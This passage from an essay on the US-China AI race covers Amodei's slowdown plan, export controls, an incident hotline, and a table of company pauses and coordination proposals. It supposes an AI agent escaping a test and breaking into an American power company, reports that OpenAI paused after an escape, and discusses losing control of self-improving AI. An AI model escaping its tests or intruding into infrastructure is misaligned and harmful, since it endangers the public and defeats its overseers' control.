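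This limit may be tight. If China's best developers are about as far behind as the best open-weight models, roughly four to ten months, American companies could slow down by less than a year in total before losing their lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so his plan needs China to slow down too, voluntarily or otherwise. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. According to Mowshowitz, he also supports three bills to restrain China and argues that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

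Export controls could lengthen the American lead, but they may also make cooperation harder. Chinese officials who can't buy advanced chips for their country may see an American call for joint restraint as an attempt to lock in that lead. In the stag hunt, the controls make it less dangerous for the United States to hold back, but they may also make China less likely to trust that the United States will hold back.

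Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He argues that a slightly better model would not obviously produce military domination, because countries also depend on factories, energy, engineers and allies. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

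These are good questions, but they don't remove the risk. A few months' lead probably matters little for ordinary products, but it could matter a lot if AI has begun to improve itself quickly. That is also when a hurried developer would be most likely to lose control. Winning the race may therefore be more dangerous when the case for winning it is stronger, which is why Carlsmith's example has a 50% chance of extinction even for the winner.

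The two governments have made a small start. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September, around a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and broke into an American power company, a quick call could keep officials in Washington from mistaking the accident for an attack and help both sides shut the agent down. But a hotline can't show whether either country is training a more powerful model, and it helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

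### What had changed by December

The companies have slowed some of their own work but have not agreed on a common pace. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (Landymore, 2026: *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said the delay was not a response to any particular security incident.

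| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools to pace development across the industry (July) | METR has evaluators inside Anthropic, but nobody has a system for verifying a slowdown at every company |
| A slower pace, endorsed by leaders of four companies (September) | OpenAI paused after an escape; Anthropic has delayed one training run and adopted a 14-day waiting period |
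| Legal room for companies to coordinate | The administration has rejected a broad exemption; federal agencies are reviewing their guidance on how competitors may work together |
| Coordination with China | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline, which would not limit development |
| Shared checks at capability thresholds (November) | OpenAI has proposed them, but the thresholds and the standard for passing remain open |

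Anthropic's delay partly answers Sacks's dare, since nobody forced the company to delay. But Lifland estimates that a postponement like this delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A more useful test of the September endorsements would be for each company to publish its conditions for stopping: which rivals would have to stop too, for how long, and whose verification it would accept. Anthropic's offer to pause if others do leaves most of these conditions unspecified. Each company could write its conditions without consulting the others, and governments could then see how much the conditions differ.
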